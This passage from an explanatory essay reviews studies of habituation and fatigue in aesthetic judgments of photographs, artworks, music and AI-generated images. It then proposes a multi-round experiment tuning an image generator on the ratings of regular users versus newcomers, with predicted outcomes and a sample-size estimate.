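People may get used to warmth in conversation, a social trait, differently from how they get used to colour or composition. Experiments on art are more relevant in this respect, but most last less than an hour.

In *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people the same 40 black-and-white photographs of buildings twice. Half were ordinary photographs, and the other half each combined nine exposures into a blurred, ambiguous image. People judged each picture as beautiful or not beautiful while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity.

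| Measure | Ordinary, first | Ordinary, second | Multiple exposure, first | Multiple exposure, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged beautiful | 59% | 57% | 30% | 31% |
| Brain response at 1.2–3 seconds (microvolts) | 1.58 | −0.57 | 1.47 | 0.97 |
| Brain response at 3–5 seconds (microvolts) | 0.46 | −2.05 | −0.77 | −1.37 |

The brain response in the table is a slow signal that usually grows with sustained attention and emotional interest. It fell significantly for the ordinary photographs but not for the ambiguous ones, as Berlyne's theory would suggest if ambiguity takes longer to wear off. People's judgments of beauty hardly changed. Gustafsson and colleagues similarly found that people's looking times shifted but their ratings of new pictures did not.

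If attention drops before ratings do, boredom would show up late in preference data. But the result is preliminary, because the second viewing always came in the second half of the experiment, so tiredness may have contributed, and because two viewings are very few. People also called the ordinary photographs beautiful almost twice as often at both viewings, so a generator tuned on either set of judgments would favour them.

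More repetition doesn't reliably increase liking. *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences* (Smith, 2025) reports experiments in which repetition didn't make people like abstract paintings more, and people found the paintings less moving after three repetitions.

#### A long series of artworks

A generator's user, like a museum visitor, mostly sees new pictures. Museum visitors spend less time on each work as they go on. Mikuni, Specker and colleagues (2022), in *Is There a General "Art Fatigue" Effect?*, reproduced this decline in three laboratory studies, and ratings of beauty fell along with viewing times. In one study, participants couldn't finish early by looking at each work for less time. The decline occurred among both Eastern and Western participants.

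A general decline like this affects a generator only if people tire of some kinds of picture faster than others. Equal boredom with all the tunes would likewise have left DarwinTunes unchanged.

*The power of something new* tested whether habituation causes the decline and whether novelty can reverse it. One group saw artworks in blocks, each from a single category, while the other saw the categories mixed together. If people habituate to a category, their viewing times should fall within a block and recover when the next one begins. The experiments, with 31 and 73 people, found no evidence of habituation, and novelty had mixed effects. The samples were small and could have missed a modest effect, but the results don't support the idea that a change of style reliably restores interest.

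Music provides some evidence that people tire of similar items. For *Melodic contour supersedes short-term statistical learning in expressive accentuation*, a computer generated melodies from very simple rules, so many sounded alike. Ratings of pleasantness fell over the 15 to 20 minutes of listening. The researchers suspect that the similarity caused the decline, partly because earlier experiments of this type had not found one. A second group listening to more varied melodies for the same time would have tested this.

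#### AI-generated work

Few experiments have shown people AI-generated work repeatedly. In Smith's first experiment, repeatedly seeing AI-generated surrealist paintings made people more likely to think that a person had painted them, but the effect disappeared in a larger sample. For AI-generated music, the review *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* concludes that there is too little evidence to say how listeners respond in the long term, and calls for studies of repeated listening.

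The longest record is an interview study, *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which followed 17 Chinese digital painters from 2021 to 2025, 13 of whom stayed to the end. The painters' feelings about AI went from excitement to fatigue and then to calmer reflection. This suggests that excitement about AI can fade over years, but painters also compete with AI for work, and their feelings about that are hard to separate from their taste in pictures.

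### The missing experiment

None of these studies retuned a generator on the ratings of people who had grown used to it. An experiment that did so could combine the month-long chatbot study with the design that Madison and Schiölde used for music, where every listener heard all levels of complexity. It might work as follows:

1. Researchers choose an image generator and a feature they can measure without asking the raters, such as the strength of the colours. They recruit several hundred regular users and pay them to make pictures every weekday for three months.
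2. Every two weeks, the regulars choose between pairs of new pictures. A fresh group of people who have never used the generator judges the same pairs.
3. The researchers tune one copy of the generator on the regulars' choices and another on the newcomers' choices, both from the same base model and with the same penalty. A third copy keeps learning from the first round's choices, as a test of frozen ratings.
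4. The regulars use the copy tuned on their own choices for the next two weeks, and the cycle repeats for six rounds.
5. In every round, both groups also rate a fixed collection of anchor pictures, which show the same subjects at five strengths of colour. The researchers never use these ratings for tuning.

The anchor pictures make up for the main weakness of the chatbot experiment because everyone rates all five strengths, so the researchers can estimate each person's favourite strength and see whether it changes. Regulars who saw the same anchors six times might tire of them, so the researchers should divide the collection into six matched sets and show each regular a different set in each round. They could use the newcomers' ratings to identify any set that is unusually appealing.

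The table gives the results that different explanations predict.

| Explanation | Regulars' favourite strength | Newcomers' favourite strength | Copy tuned on regulars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation to strength | rises | steady | stronger colours than the newcomers' copy |
| Boredom with the style | no steady trend | steady | changes style, if it still can |
| Mere exposure | moves towards what they see | steady | stays near its current strength |
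| General tiredness | steady, with lower ratings overall | steady | much like the newcomers' copy |
| Reward-model errors | steady | steady | may overshoot, as may the newcomers' copy |

The anchors should also include pictures in other styles with equally strong colours, so that researchers can detect boredom with a style. Since tiredness could come from the rating task itself, another group should spend the three months using and rating pictures from the untuned base model.

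The worked example helps estimate how many people this experiment would need. If regulars adapted fully to each new average, their copy would reach an intensity of 2.36 by the fourth round while the newcomers' copy stayed at 0.80, a difference that even a small experiment should detect. If they adapted by only a fifth, roughly as people did with lip sizes, their favourite would end up only about 0.19 above the newcomers'. If individual favourites have a standard deviation of 1, the experiment would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap in a single comparison at the usual significance level. Kirk and colleagues had about 400 at each dose, so an experiment of this size is realistic. Measuring how much each regular's favourite had changed since the first round could reduce the number needed.

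True newcomers may be hard to find, because someone who has never used the generator may still have seen thousands of AI-generated pictures online and be partly habituated before the first round. The researchers could ask participants how many such pictures they have seen and compare those who have seen many with those who have seen few. They could also start from a style that is rare online, so that regulars and newcomers are equally unfamiliar with it.
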